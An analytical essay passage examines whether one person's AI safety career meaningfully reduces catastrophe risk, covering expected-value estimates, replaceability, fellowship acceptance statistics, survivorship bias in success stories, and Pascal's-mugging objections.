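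A reader objected that this gives the average effect instead of the marginal one. The chance of success with 500 people is probably much more than half the chance with 1,000. As an invented example, suppose 500 researchers would have an 8% chance of averting disaster and 1,000 would have a 10% chance. The average for the thousand is 100 microdooms each, but the last 500 add only 40 each. The author agreed and added a correction to the spreadsheet, based on what the user thought would happen if the field were half its size.

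Another reader doubted that anyone could write down how results depend on the number of researchers, and thought that extra people might sometimes add more than those before them, as when a surgeon moves to a town without one. But averages would still overstate what most people add if the field already has plenty of workers like them.

The other estimate of this kind, from April 2026, has a low version and a middle one. In the low version, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1%. In the middle version, 2,500 researchers work for five years and together have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%. Each researcher's equal share is a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction in the low version and a 1 in 100,000 chance, or 10 microdooms, in the middle one.

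The author then converted these estimates into years of life. In the low version, a year of research saves about 40 years of life, roughly one person's remaining lifetime, which the author noted is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to an effective charity. In the middle version, a year of research saves about a million years of life, or one life for every five minutes of work.

The two versions differ by a factor of about 24,000, nearly all of it from guesses. The chance of success, the size of the reduction and the number of researchers account for a factor of 1,000. Different assumptions about the years of life lost to extinction and the length of the research account for the remaining factor of 24. The calculation also treats "5%" as five percentage points, since it multiplies that figure by all the years of life lost to extinction. If the risk of extinction is 10% and the field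 removes 5% of that risk, the middle version gives 1 microdoom per researcher instead of 10. Both versions are averages, so the marginal effect is probably lower.

### Which inputs are measured

The models look alike on the page, but their inputs differ greatly in quality.

| Input | Values in the models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | About 8 billion | Measured |
| Size of the workforce today | 350 to 2,500 | Rough counts and guesses |
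| How unequal researchers' effects are | From the Norwegian figures to a 90/10 split | Measured for publications, guessed for risk |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.75% to more than 20% | Forecasts and assumptions |
| Time left to work | 3.6 to 20 years | Forecasts and guesses |
| Share of the contribution that counts after replaceability | 30%, or not included | Guess |
| Benefit of doubling the field | 0.04 to 1.25 percentage points | Guess |

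The risk of catastrophe is uncertain, but forecasts of it exist. Besides the tournament, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers produced a median estimate of 5%. Using that figure in the student's model gives a bare chance of about 1 in 2.4 million. The result changes depending on which forecasters one trusts.

The benefit of doubling the field has no similar support. The student said that nobody had measured it and that it was the input they were least confident about. The estimate came from a reader's objection to the 2022 table. The reader wrote that the results would be similar but somewhat smaller "if we thought" that a doubling was worth a relative reduction in risk of 5–10%, a hypothetical meant to show how a marginal calculation would work. Four years later, the lower end of that range was the default in a calculator that people could use to choose a career. The 2023 figure of 20 percentage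 points has no better support, since its author chose it as a parameter and invited readers to try others.

Probably no one can directly measure how much extra work on AI safety lowers the risk, because researchers cannot compare a world with 1,100 people working on it to an otherwise identical world with 2,200. Expert opinion does not narrow the estimate much either. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, which suggests that they expected more of it to help. But most respondents thought that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want, was harder than other problems in AI. According to 80,000 Hours, some people think that reducing the risk is virtually impossible without stopping all AI development, while many experts see promising approaches.

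If those pessimists are right, doubling the number of technical researchers would achieve almost nothing, while doubling the number of people who campaign for a halt might achieve a lot. A single figure for the whole field hides that difference. The models also leave out work that increases the risk, and including it could make the figure negative, meaning that the extra work does harm on balance.

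We can partly get around the missing measurement by calculating how small the benefit could be before the verdict changed. To match Lewis's average UK doctor, as calculated earlier, an AI safety career has to lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 2.7 billion. Adding one person to a field of 1,100 is 1/760 of a doubling, so the career matches the doctor's if doubling the field would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.5 million. This is more than a thousand times smaller than the benefit in the student's original model, with its 0.75% risk. If a career has only 30% of its apparent effect because of replaceability, doubling the field would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 1.1 million, which is still small.

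By this benchmark, the claim that one person's efforts matter in expected value holds even if the guesses are very far off, provided that the work does more good than harm and that it makes sense to multiply such small chances by such large stakes. Tougher benchmarks leave less room for error. The student asked whether working on AI safety would do more good than a particular annual donation, and an error of a factor of ten could reverse the answer for someone with a lot of money to give.

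The errors may also tend towards optimism. GiveWell, which studies health programmes whose results people can observe, warned in 2011 that estimates of this kind need large downward adjustments when their inputs are guesses. The more closely its staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they tended to find. Estimates for AI safety have been checked much less. Checking the student's estimate turned up a total about twice what its inputs imply and a risk figure 33 times lower than the forecast it was supposed to come from.

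## Whose contribution is hard to replace

The estimates of one career's effect all start with someone who already works in AI safety. Most people who hear that their work can make a difference don't yet have such a job, and if they don't get one, someone else often will. How much this matters depends on replaceability, or how much of the same work someone else would have done anyway.

### Following the displaced candidate

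Suppose Ana gets a research job at a safety organisation and does 100 units of useful work a year. Without her, the organisation would have hired Ben, who would have done 90. On the "simple analysis" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), Ana makes a difference of 10 units a year.

But Ben then takes a job at a second organisation, where he does 70 units a year and displaces Cal, who would have done 65. Cal joins a software company and does nothing for AI safety.

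| | With Ana | Without Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 |
| Ben | 70 | 90 |
| Cal | 0 | 65 |
| Total | 170 | 155 |

Ana therefore adds 15 units of research, 10 at the first organisation and 5 at the second. Todd called this chain of replacements the "iteration effect" and developed an analysis that counts every step. The total of 15 units is correct only if Ana would otherwise have done nothing for AI safety. If she would instead have donated enough to fund 20 units of research, taking the job made things slightly worse.

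How much Ana adds depends heavily on how the chain ends. If the second organisation had nobody suitable except Ben, the total without Ana would be 90 and she would add 80. If Ben gave up on AI safety after losing to Ana, Cal would keep his job and she would add only 10. A newcomer adds almost a whole worker when posts stay empty for lack of good people, but if the number of posts is fixed, each newcomer eventually pushes someone out and the difference is a sum of small gaps.

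80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) takes the second view of many skilled jobs. The organisation had made replaceability one of its key ideas but came to give it less weight, partly because employers often leave a skilled job empty when a good candidate turns it down. The calculation also matters to people who don't judge acts purely by their consequences. MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career.

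### What one more applicant adds

People who encourage others to apply argue that a larger pool raises the expected quality of the person hired, even if most applicants are rejected. They are right, and we can calculate by how much.

If candidates' usefulness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the employer always chooses the best of n applicants, the expected usefulness of the person hired is 100n/(n + 1). This is 91 for ten applicants, 99 for a hundred and 99.85 for 670. Adding one more applicant to the 670 raises it by about 0.0002, which is the newcomer's 1 in 671 chance of being the best multiplied by an average lead of 0.15 over the runner-up. This is the simple analysis averaged over everyone who might have got the job.

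A bigger pool of candidates helps more if ability is very unequal. If usefulness follows a Pareto distribution in which the best tenth of candidates do about a third of the work, doubling the pool raises the expected usefulness of the best candidate by about 41%, however large the pool already is. The best candidate would also be twice as useful as the runner-up on average, so a few people would be very hard to replace.

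However, employers have to recognise the strongest applicants, and selection methods predict performance only moderately well. In one retrospective assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two strongest performers had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Such mistakes reduce the benefit of a larger pool. Reading applications also takes time, about six hours for 670 applications at 30 seconds each, or 56 hours at five minutes each.

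### The odds of getting in

The best public figures on entry come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
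| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 of the people with offers accepted. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who received no offer went on a waiting list. Mentors had therefore considered one more person good enough to rank for every two who received an offer, so the weaker successful applicants probably had close substitutes, though the strongest may not have had any.

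Other programmes are at least as selective. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, put its own acceptance rate at about 3% in 2026 and that of similar programmes at 1–5%. Jobs can be even harder to get. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* reported 670 applications for a single post. Yet several interviewees said that such posts can stay empty for months because some employers would rather leave them unfilled than risk a bad hire. An applicant who could do one of these jobs well would therefore be hard to replace, even when hundreds of others apply.

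AI safety is mostly short of experienced people. Fellowships train many junior researchers, but organisations struggle to find senior researchers to supervise them, heads of operations, and people with deep knowledge of both technology and policy. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. People in their first job in the field are therefore usually the easiest to replace.

An acceptance rate is also a poor guide to one person's chances. Pivotal's organisers argue in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* that applicants know things about their own skills that the average leaves out. A discouraged applicant replied that this could make matters worse, because a few people may have a very good chance each time and the majority almost none. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of applicants have a 45% chance each time they apply and the rest have a 1.3%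 chance. The average is 5.7%, as at MATS. After ten applications, nearly everyone in the strong group would have had an offer, but only about one in eight of the others would. If every applicant had the same 5.7% chance each time, 44% would have had an offer by then.

Rejected applicants rarely learn which group they belong to. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Nearly all of them encouraged people to apply again, and many sent everyone the same letter. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* gives some support for this advice, reporting that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. But people who came close the first time, or who have since improved, are probably more likely to try again, so the comparison doesn't show that an average rejected applicant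 would more than double their chances by reapplying.

### Is competition getting worse?

*AI safety undervalues founders* says that fellowship applications at MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year while "deployed research talent" is growing only 1.25-fold, but it gives no source for either figure. The essay argues that the field needs more founders. Its author, who helped MATS expand, wrote it with ChatGPT and warned of "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

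The 1.25 probably describes the whole field, not MATS. It likely comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a September 2025 count of the workforce, since the growth rates reported there for technical and other work average about 25%.

The 1.8 figure is harder to reconcile with the programme's own records. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for five successive cohorts, which alternate between summer and winter. Compared with the same season a year earlier, applications grew by factors of 1.23, 1.48 and 1.52. The average annual growth factor from summer 2024 to summer 2026 was 1.37. The 1.8 figure may include unfinished applications.

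If applications grow 1.8-fold a year and jobs 1.25-fold, the number of applications per job doubles in just under two years. If applications grow 1.37-fold instead, doubling takes nearly eight years. Pivotal's organisers guess that acceptance rates have stayed roughly constant for about two years because programmes have expanded, and their own fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. But MATS has become much more selective since summer 2022, when it accepted a third of its applicants.

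More fellowship places do not mean more jobs afterwards. Workforce growth of 25% would add about 275 jobs a year, and at least seven people are expected to complete research fellowships in 2026 for each of those jobs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is more encouraging, with about 80% of alumni still in AI safety, but it covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. The workforce count also misses many employers, so the true ratio is probably well below seven fellows per new job, though nobody seems to have measured it.

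### What unsuccessful applicants do

Very little is known about what happens to applicants whom training programmes reject. A 2026 audit of 17 programmes found that none had published any follow-up of these applicants, although the programmes hold their scores and contact details. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would show what a place on a programme adds, at least for borderline candidates.

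*New talent is coming to AI safety* offers some anecdotal evidence from interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety. They had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, policy and technology. Seven could no longer justify the effort. Five had started to build something independently, such as a consultancy, and three were considering it. The sample is small, and most of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, so frustrated people may be overrepresented.

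Some rejected applicants could clearly do the work. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd, who helps to run the programme, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers without better options. *Lateral workshop applications* likewise reports that the organisers had no room for some top candidates. People like these are held back by the number of places, so persuading more of them to apply adds little until somebody creates more places.

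For a student, then, "your work can make a difference" is a claim about work they may never get to do. If we multiply the 16 microdooms of the diminishing-returns model by a 5.7% chance of getting in and by the Pennsylvania student's 30% allowance for replaceability, we get roughly 0.27 microdooms, or 1 in 3.7 million. This is too pessimistic for someone who would keep trying, because it treats a single application as the only way in, but the 16 microdooms are themselves optimistic.

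Applying may still be worthwhile for the applicant. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, but Pivotal's organisers expect an application to their fellowship to take two to four hours. Their calculator gives the example of an undergraduate who has a 2% chance of getting in and for whom the fellowship is worth £12,500 more than the alternative. That chance is worth £250. Subtracting £80 for four hours of work and adding £10 for what the student learns leaves an expected gain of £180. Applicants can include the good they would do for the world, but the calculator has no term for the good that the next candidate would have done with the same place. If £5,000 of the value is good done for the world and the next candidate would have supplied 90% of it, the expected gain falls to £90.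 The student should still apply, though mostly for their own benefit.

### When the replacement is a machine

The next candidate may be an AI. In May 2026 Todd told Qureshi that forecasters he trusts saw a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Each leading company could then run the equivalent of ten million researchers. If these AIs could do safety research as well as people, one more person would make almost no difference from then on.

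Todd expects the value of human work to rise before it falls. Analysing images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, so software that does it makes radiologists perhaps 20–30% more productive, and their employment has gone up. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for 20 years until customers moved online. Todd advises people to learn skills that complement AI, such as reviewing the code it writes, or skills that are hard to automate, such as management and judgement in messy situations.

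These examples are about employment and pay, which can rise even if each worker is easy to replace. They also average over everyone in an occupation, while in AI safety the effect seems to vary with experience. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, describes three kinds of researcher: "connectors" who define new lines of research, "iterators" who develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers" who help teams grow. Organisations have mostly wanted iterators, but that is changing as they grow and coding agents take over more of the engineering. Many beginners also start by running experiments for someone else. Automation therefore probably makes senior people harder to replace and beginners easier to replace.

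There are exceptions. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* recounts how an applicant with no machine learning experience on their CV got a place with OpenAI's safety team. If AI can do the engineering, people with good ideas but little training can do research that used to be closed to them, though AI would lower the same barrier for everyone else with good ideas.

Kidd also gave a reason why research done now could keep its value after automation. Many researchers hope to build AI systems that speed up safety research more than they speed up AI development in general. The better people understand the problems beforehand, the easier it will be to hand the work over. On this view, the human contributions that are hardest to replace are those that must be made before anyone can trust AI systems to do the rest. If AI systems could redo a piece of work a year later, doing it now makes the results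 available at most a year sooner.

Short timelines also affect whether training is worthwhile. In the *Your Biggest Lever* episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Todd calculated that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive needs roughly four or five years to make up for the lost work. The Pennsylvania student expected only 3.6 useful years. A year of training would leave 2.6 years at 120% productivity, which equals about 3.1 years at the student's current productivity, so the training would reduce the student's total output.

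### People who seem to have changed something

Some individuals, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, appear to have had far more influence than any of these averages suggest. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in *Vox* that May, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's equity.

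The terms would probably have come out eventually, because many people had seen them and the resignations of two prominent OpenAI researchers that same month had drawn reporters' attention to departures. But people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so a former employee who had refused was unusually valuable as a source. Few people were in that position, and fewer would have given up so much money. A reasonable guess is that Kokotajlo brought the change forward by some months, perhaps more, and that Piper deserves part of the credit. It is less certain that the change made a catastrophe less likely, because letting former employees speak helps only if they know something important and someone acts on it.

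Sneha Revanur held no position when she founded the youth group Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020 at age 15. She started it to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Voters rejected the measure by about 56% to 44%, but the bail industry and several civil rights groups had also campaigned against it, so it would almost certainly have failed without her.

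In 2025 Encode helped defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists Encode among several unlikely allies, including the child-safety lobby and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin suggests no single group was needed, although it can exaggerate how secure the result was, because many senators joined once the outcome was clear. The night before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise she had been negotiating that might have saved a shorter moratorium. Her decision probably mattered more than any one group's campaign, and she could make it only because she was one of a hundred senators.

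Founding Encode may be Revanur's more distinctive contribution. Someone who takes an advertised job displaces a runner-up, whereas a founder may displace nobody. Without her, there might have been no comparable youth group for years. But other groups might then have received the donations and volunteers that went to Encode, and nobody has estimated what those groups would have achieved.

### Why success stories reveal little about the odds

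Todd complained on *Your Biggest Lever* that much careers advice is "a bunch of stories of successful people". People choose these stories because they ended well. Suppose that 10,000 people each try to change how AI companies behave. About ten will succeed if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and about a hundred if each has a 1 in 100 chance. A journalist who wants three success stories can find them in both cases, and they may be equally impressive, even though a reader's chances are ten times better in the second.

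In terms of probability, the profiles describe what people are like given that they succeeded. A reader needs the reverse, the chance of success given what the reader is like:

chance of success for people like the reader = number of them who succeeded / number of them who tried

At most, success stories help us estimate the top of this fraction. The same limit applies to the qualities that successful people share. If all three people in the profiles were persistent, we still can't tell whether persistence helps until someone checks how many of the people who failed were persistent too.

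Fellowships have the same problem on a smaller scale. The fellow who got in without machine learning experience advises others to apply even if they feel unqualified. That may be good advice, but people who followed it and didn't get into MATS are less likely to publish a guide. MATS warns that the respondents to its survey of 123 alumni are heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful. Todd's account of how 80,000 Hours began is another example. About 24 people came to the first talk, in Oxford, and about six eventually changed their lives completely. Student talks after which nobody changed anything are presumably far more common, but people have little reason to remember them.

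A single case can still prove that an effect is possible and show what made it possible, which for Kokotajlo was inside knowledge and the willingness to lose a great deal of money. To estimate the odds for others in his position, we would have to know how many departing employees saw the same terms, how many refused to sign, and what happened when they did.

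## Whether a tiny chance of a vast benefit makes the claim true

Most people who try to prevent an AI catastrophe will not change whether one happens. Someone who tells them that their efforts matter can accept this and still argue as follows:

1. The stakes are enormous.
2. One person can slightly change the probability of a catastrophe.
3. The importance of an act is its expected value.
4. So one person's efforts matter greatly.

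A large enough number in the first premise can make up for almost any small number in the second. This makes the argument powerful but also makes critics suspicious.

### How much is at stake

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what he considered a conservative estimate of the stakes. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10¹⁶ people have yet to live. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives:

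10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this sum misleading, though not strictly false, because it confuses the risk in one period with the risk over all time. The multiplication works only if an act raises the chance that humanity survives all ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. At 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, it would have to cut the risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad's figure is 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the risk for this century, which many people who worry about existential risk put at 15–20%.

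People alive now can mostly affect the risk in their own century. If they prevent a catastrophe, later generations get a chance to live but face dangers of their own. With a billion lives per century and a constant risk r, lowering this century's risk by f saves an expected

f × 1 billion / r

lives. For f = 1 in 100 million and r = 20%, that is 50 lives instead of 100 million. The formula also has an odd consequence for anyone who argues from danger to importance. The higher the risk in every century, the less humanity gains by surviving this one.

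The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. A reader of a shorter version of Thorstad's argument imagined a risk of 10% in each of the next ten centuries and one in a million per century after that. Lowering this century's risk by 1 in 100 million would then save about 3.9 million lives in expectation. The reader thought the chance of such a long safe period was at least 5%, which alone would make the reduction worth about 190,000 lives. The value of the same reduction therefore varies by a factor of nearly 80,000 depending on the risk one assumes for later centuries. The number of future people may also be much smaller than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which birth rates stay below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if nothing kills humanity off.

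Efficacy claims about AI can be supported without these larger numbers. About eight billion people are alive today, so a career with a 1 in 63,000 chance of preventing human extinction would save about 127,000 of them in expectation. That alone makes the first premise true. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is needed only to defend acts with a far smaller chance of success.

### The chance that a person averts it

People who think AI safety work is a long shot are often told that the chance of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", is not small. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why this reply fails. In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion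 chance that he can do it, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people, and that the chance of hell is 50%. The 50% gives you no reason to pay. Your decision should depend on the chance that paying turns hell into heaven, which is still minute.

The counterfactual difference here is how much a person's efforts change the probability of catastrophe. A high risk leaves more room for someone to reduce it, but a person could face a 50% risk and have no means of changing it.

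Thornley nevertheless thinks that a reader's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough. He argues that the situation is unsettled and that readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. An unsettled situation does make decisions easier to change. But the four degrees show very little, because people can't always persuade those they know. Suppose each person in a chain of four links has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next. A message then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading the president at the end, and even then the president's decision might not prevent a catastrophe.

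A president is also four steps from many other people, who want different things. If 100 million people are that close, and such chains of influence cause the president to change course on AI ten times, the average person among them has caused one ten-millionth of a change. These figures are invented, but the total influence available does not grow with the number of people connected. Some people do have a good route to a decision-maker, such as a former colleague who will read their memo, and they should judge their influence by that route rather than by the number of steps.

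The estimates of what a career achieves support the second premise better, although their inputs are guesses. They range from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 100 million. Readers of Thornley's post also argued for the premise on the grounds that a person can take many actions whose effects add up. That is true, but the career estimates already include everything a person does at work.

### Pascal's mugging

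The third premise has a well-known counterexample. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to bring back double the money, then ten times the original amount. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly refuses, because he finds the larger promise harder to believe.

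The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has them and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, 99 more than the money. Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem in 2007.

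The magic is easy to dismiss, so Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces it with Bostrom's own figures for the future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that the local brewery will finish the vaccine only if it gets another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and the rest of the story one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but that only reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, or more than 2,000 days (the mugger says 200).

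Balfour's mugger then points out that every action has some tiny chance of a vast effect. Driving to one shop instead of another might mean a crash with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The two routes are unlikely to carry exactly the same risk, so an expected-value maximiser must choose between them by guessing which is less likely to end humanity. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses premise 3 to support an efficacy claim. If importance is expected value and the stakes are 10¹⁶ lives, buying groceries may matter greatly too, so the claim no longer distinguishes AI safety work from ordinary errands.

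A career in AI safety is much less far-fetched than the pint. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), Greg Lewis argues that people routinely and rightly act on one-in-a-million risks. He estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped a briefing would probably get away with it, yet most people admire pilots who rehearse for emergencies they will never face. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018), Kokotajlo found it hard to reject mainstream projects for the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thought it would be naive to prioritise such projects if the probability were one in a quadrillion.

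Airlines make millions of flights a year, so investigators can count crashes and check whether a precaution works, but nobody can do this for extinction from AI. Lewis's comparison shows that a chance of 1 in 63,000 is not too small to act on, but it gives no reason to believe that the estimate is correct. It also supports the claim more strongly for careers than for small acts. The letter in the earlier invented example had a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, a hundredth of Lewis's benchmark.

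### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to avoid being swayed by a tiny chance of a vast benefit is to treat all probabilities below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Petra Kosonen calls this probability discounting in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. It fits how people live, since hardly anyone plans their day around the chance of being hit by a meteorite.

A summary of Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* gives two historical proposals for the threshold below which a chance should be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, which most people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. In the diminishing-returns model, an AI safety career has a 1 in 63,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe if the field has 1,100 workers and a 1 in 170,000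 chance if it has 3,000. The career is worthless in both cases by Buffon's threshold, but only in the second by Condorcet's. It seems wrong that a career's value should fall to nothing because a researcher searching LinkedIn found more people in the field.

The result also depends on how one divides the work. A career of 10,000 working days with a 1 in 63,000 chance of success has an average chance of about 1 in 630 million per day. Someone who applied either threshold to each day separately would never go to work, even if the career as a whole passed.

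Kosonen raises a similar problem for groups. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and people can launch a million cheap defences, each with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it. Launching them all would have a more than 99% chance of success, but people who applied Condorcet's threshold to their own defence would launch none. Kosonen suggests that they should consider the chance that the group makes a difference. One reader of the summary objected that nobody gets to choose what the group does. A person who cares only about consequences should compare the options they have, and none of those options has the group's chance of making a difference.

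*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a more general form of the difficulty. In its example, you are on your deathbed and receive a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. You die that night, after 50,000 trades have left you with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

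Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which means that it gives up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- It is timid, which means that at some point it permits refusing an increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a very slight fall in probability.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

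Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, while discounting small probabilities is timid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* therefore does not justify premise 3, but it shows that rejecting the premise has a drawback. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, tries to avoid that drawback in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational.

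People can evaluate an AI safety career without settling this question. Someone can refuse the devil's 50,000th trade and still think that a 1 in 63,000 chance of saving eight billion people is worth a great deal. The stakes are large but definite, and people act on probabilities of this size elsewhere. Premise 3 is much harder to defend when a speaker needs 10¹⁶ lives to make up for a probability of one in a quadrillion.

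### Shrinking rough estimates

Someone who accepts expected value as the right goal can still doubt a particular estimate of it. Holden Karnofsky explained why in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

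Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charity estimates in the same way. They should begin with a prior, or what experience suggests about such acts in general, and move away from it only as far as the quality of the new estimate justifies. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the case in which both the prior and the error follow a bell curve:

adjusted value = (prior mean / prior spread² + estimate / error²) ÷ (1 / prior spread² + 1 / error²)

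Suppose that acts like this one have an average value of 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. An analyst estimates that the new act is worth 100, with an error of 50. The adjusted value is

(0 / 1 + 100 / 2,500) ÷ (1 / 1 + 1 / 2,500) = 0.04 ÷ 1.0004 ≈ 0.04

The adjustment reduces the estimate from 100 to about 0.04. An analyst who tried to be careful by counting only 1% of the estimate would get 1, which is still 25 times too high. If the error had been 1 instead of 50, the adjusted value would have been 50.

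A bigger claim can end up with a smaller value. For example, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 500 shrinks to 0.004. GiveWell uses this reasoning to reject the offer made by Pascal's mugger. If the error grows in proportion to the number of happy days the mugger promises, promising more of them makes the offer less attractive.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need shrinking, but pointed out that shrinking them is a way of calculating expected value correctly, not an objection to maximising it. He also denied that a bell curve fits cases like the mugging. The choice of curve matters greatly for careers. On a bell curve centred on the three lives that Lewis's average doctor saves, with a spread of three, David Nalin's half a million lives saved would be more than 160,000 standard deviations from the mean. That prior is too narrow, because it rules out a known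 case.

A more realistic prior allows for differences of many orders of magnitude, which means applying the formula to logarithms. Suppose that a typical helpful career saves three lives, with a spread of a factor of ten, and that the estimate of 127,000 lives for an AI safety career has an error of a factor of 100. The formula gives the estimate a fifth of the weight, and the median of the adjusted range is about 25 lives. The expected value is higher, about 210, because of the small chance of a very large effect. These inputs are guesses too, and using logarithms assumes that the effect is positive. But the calculation suggests that a figure like 127,000 should be reduced by well over 99%, which still leaves several times as many lives as the average doctor saves.

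The prior is also open to dispute. David Barry, another commenter, started with an estimate that one type of health charity saves a life for $100, and assumed this figure came from the top 5% of such charities. A typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, or about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, since their errors partly cancel out. The career estimates are not independent in this way, because nearly all of them depend on a guess about what a larger field would achieve. Ten more estimates based on that guess would add almost no support.

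### Wanting to make the difference oneself

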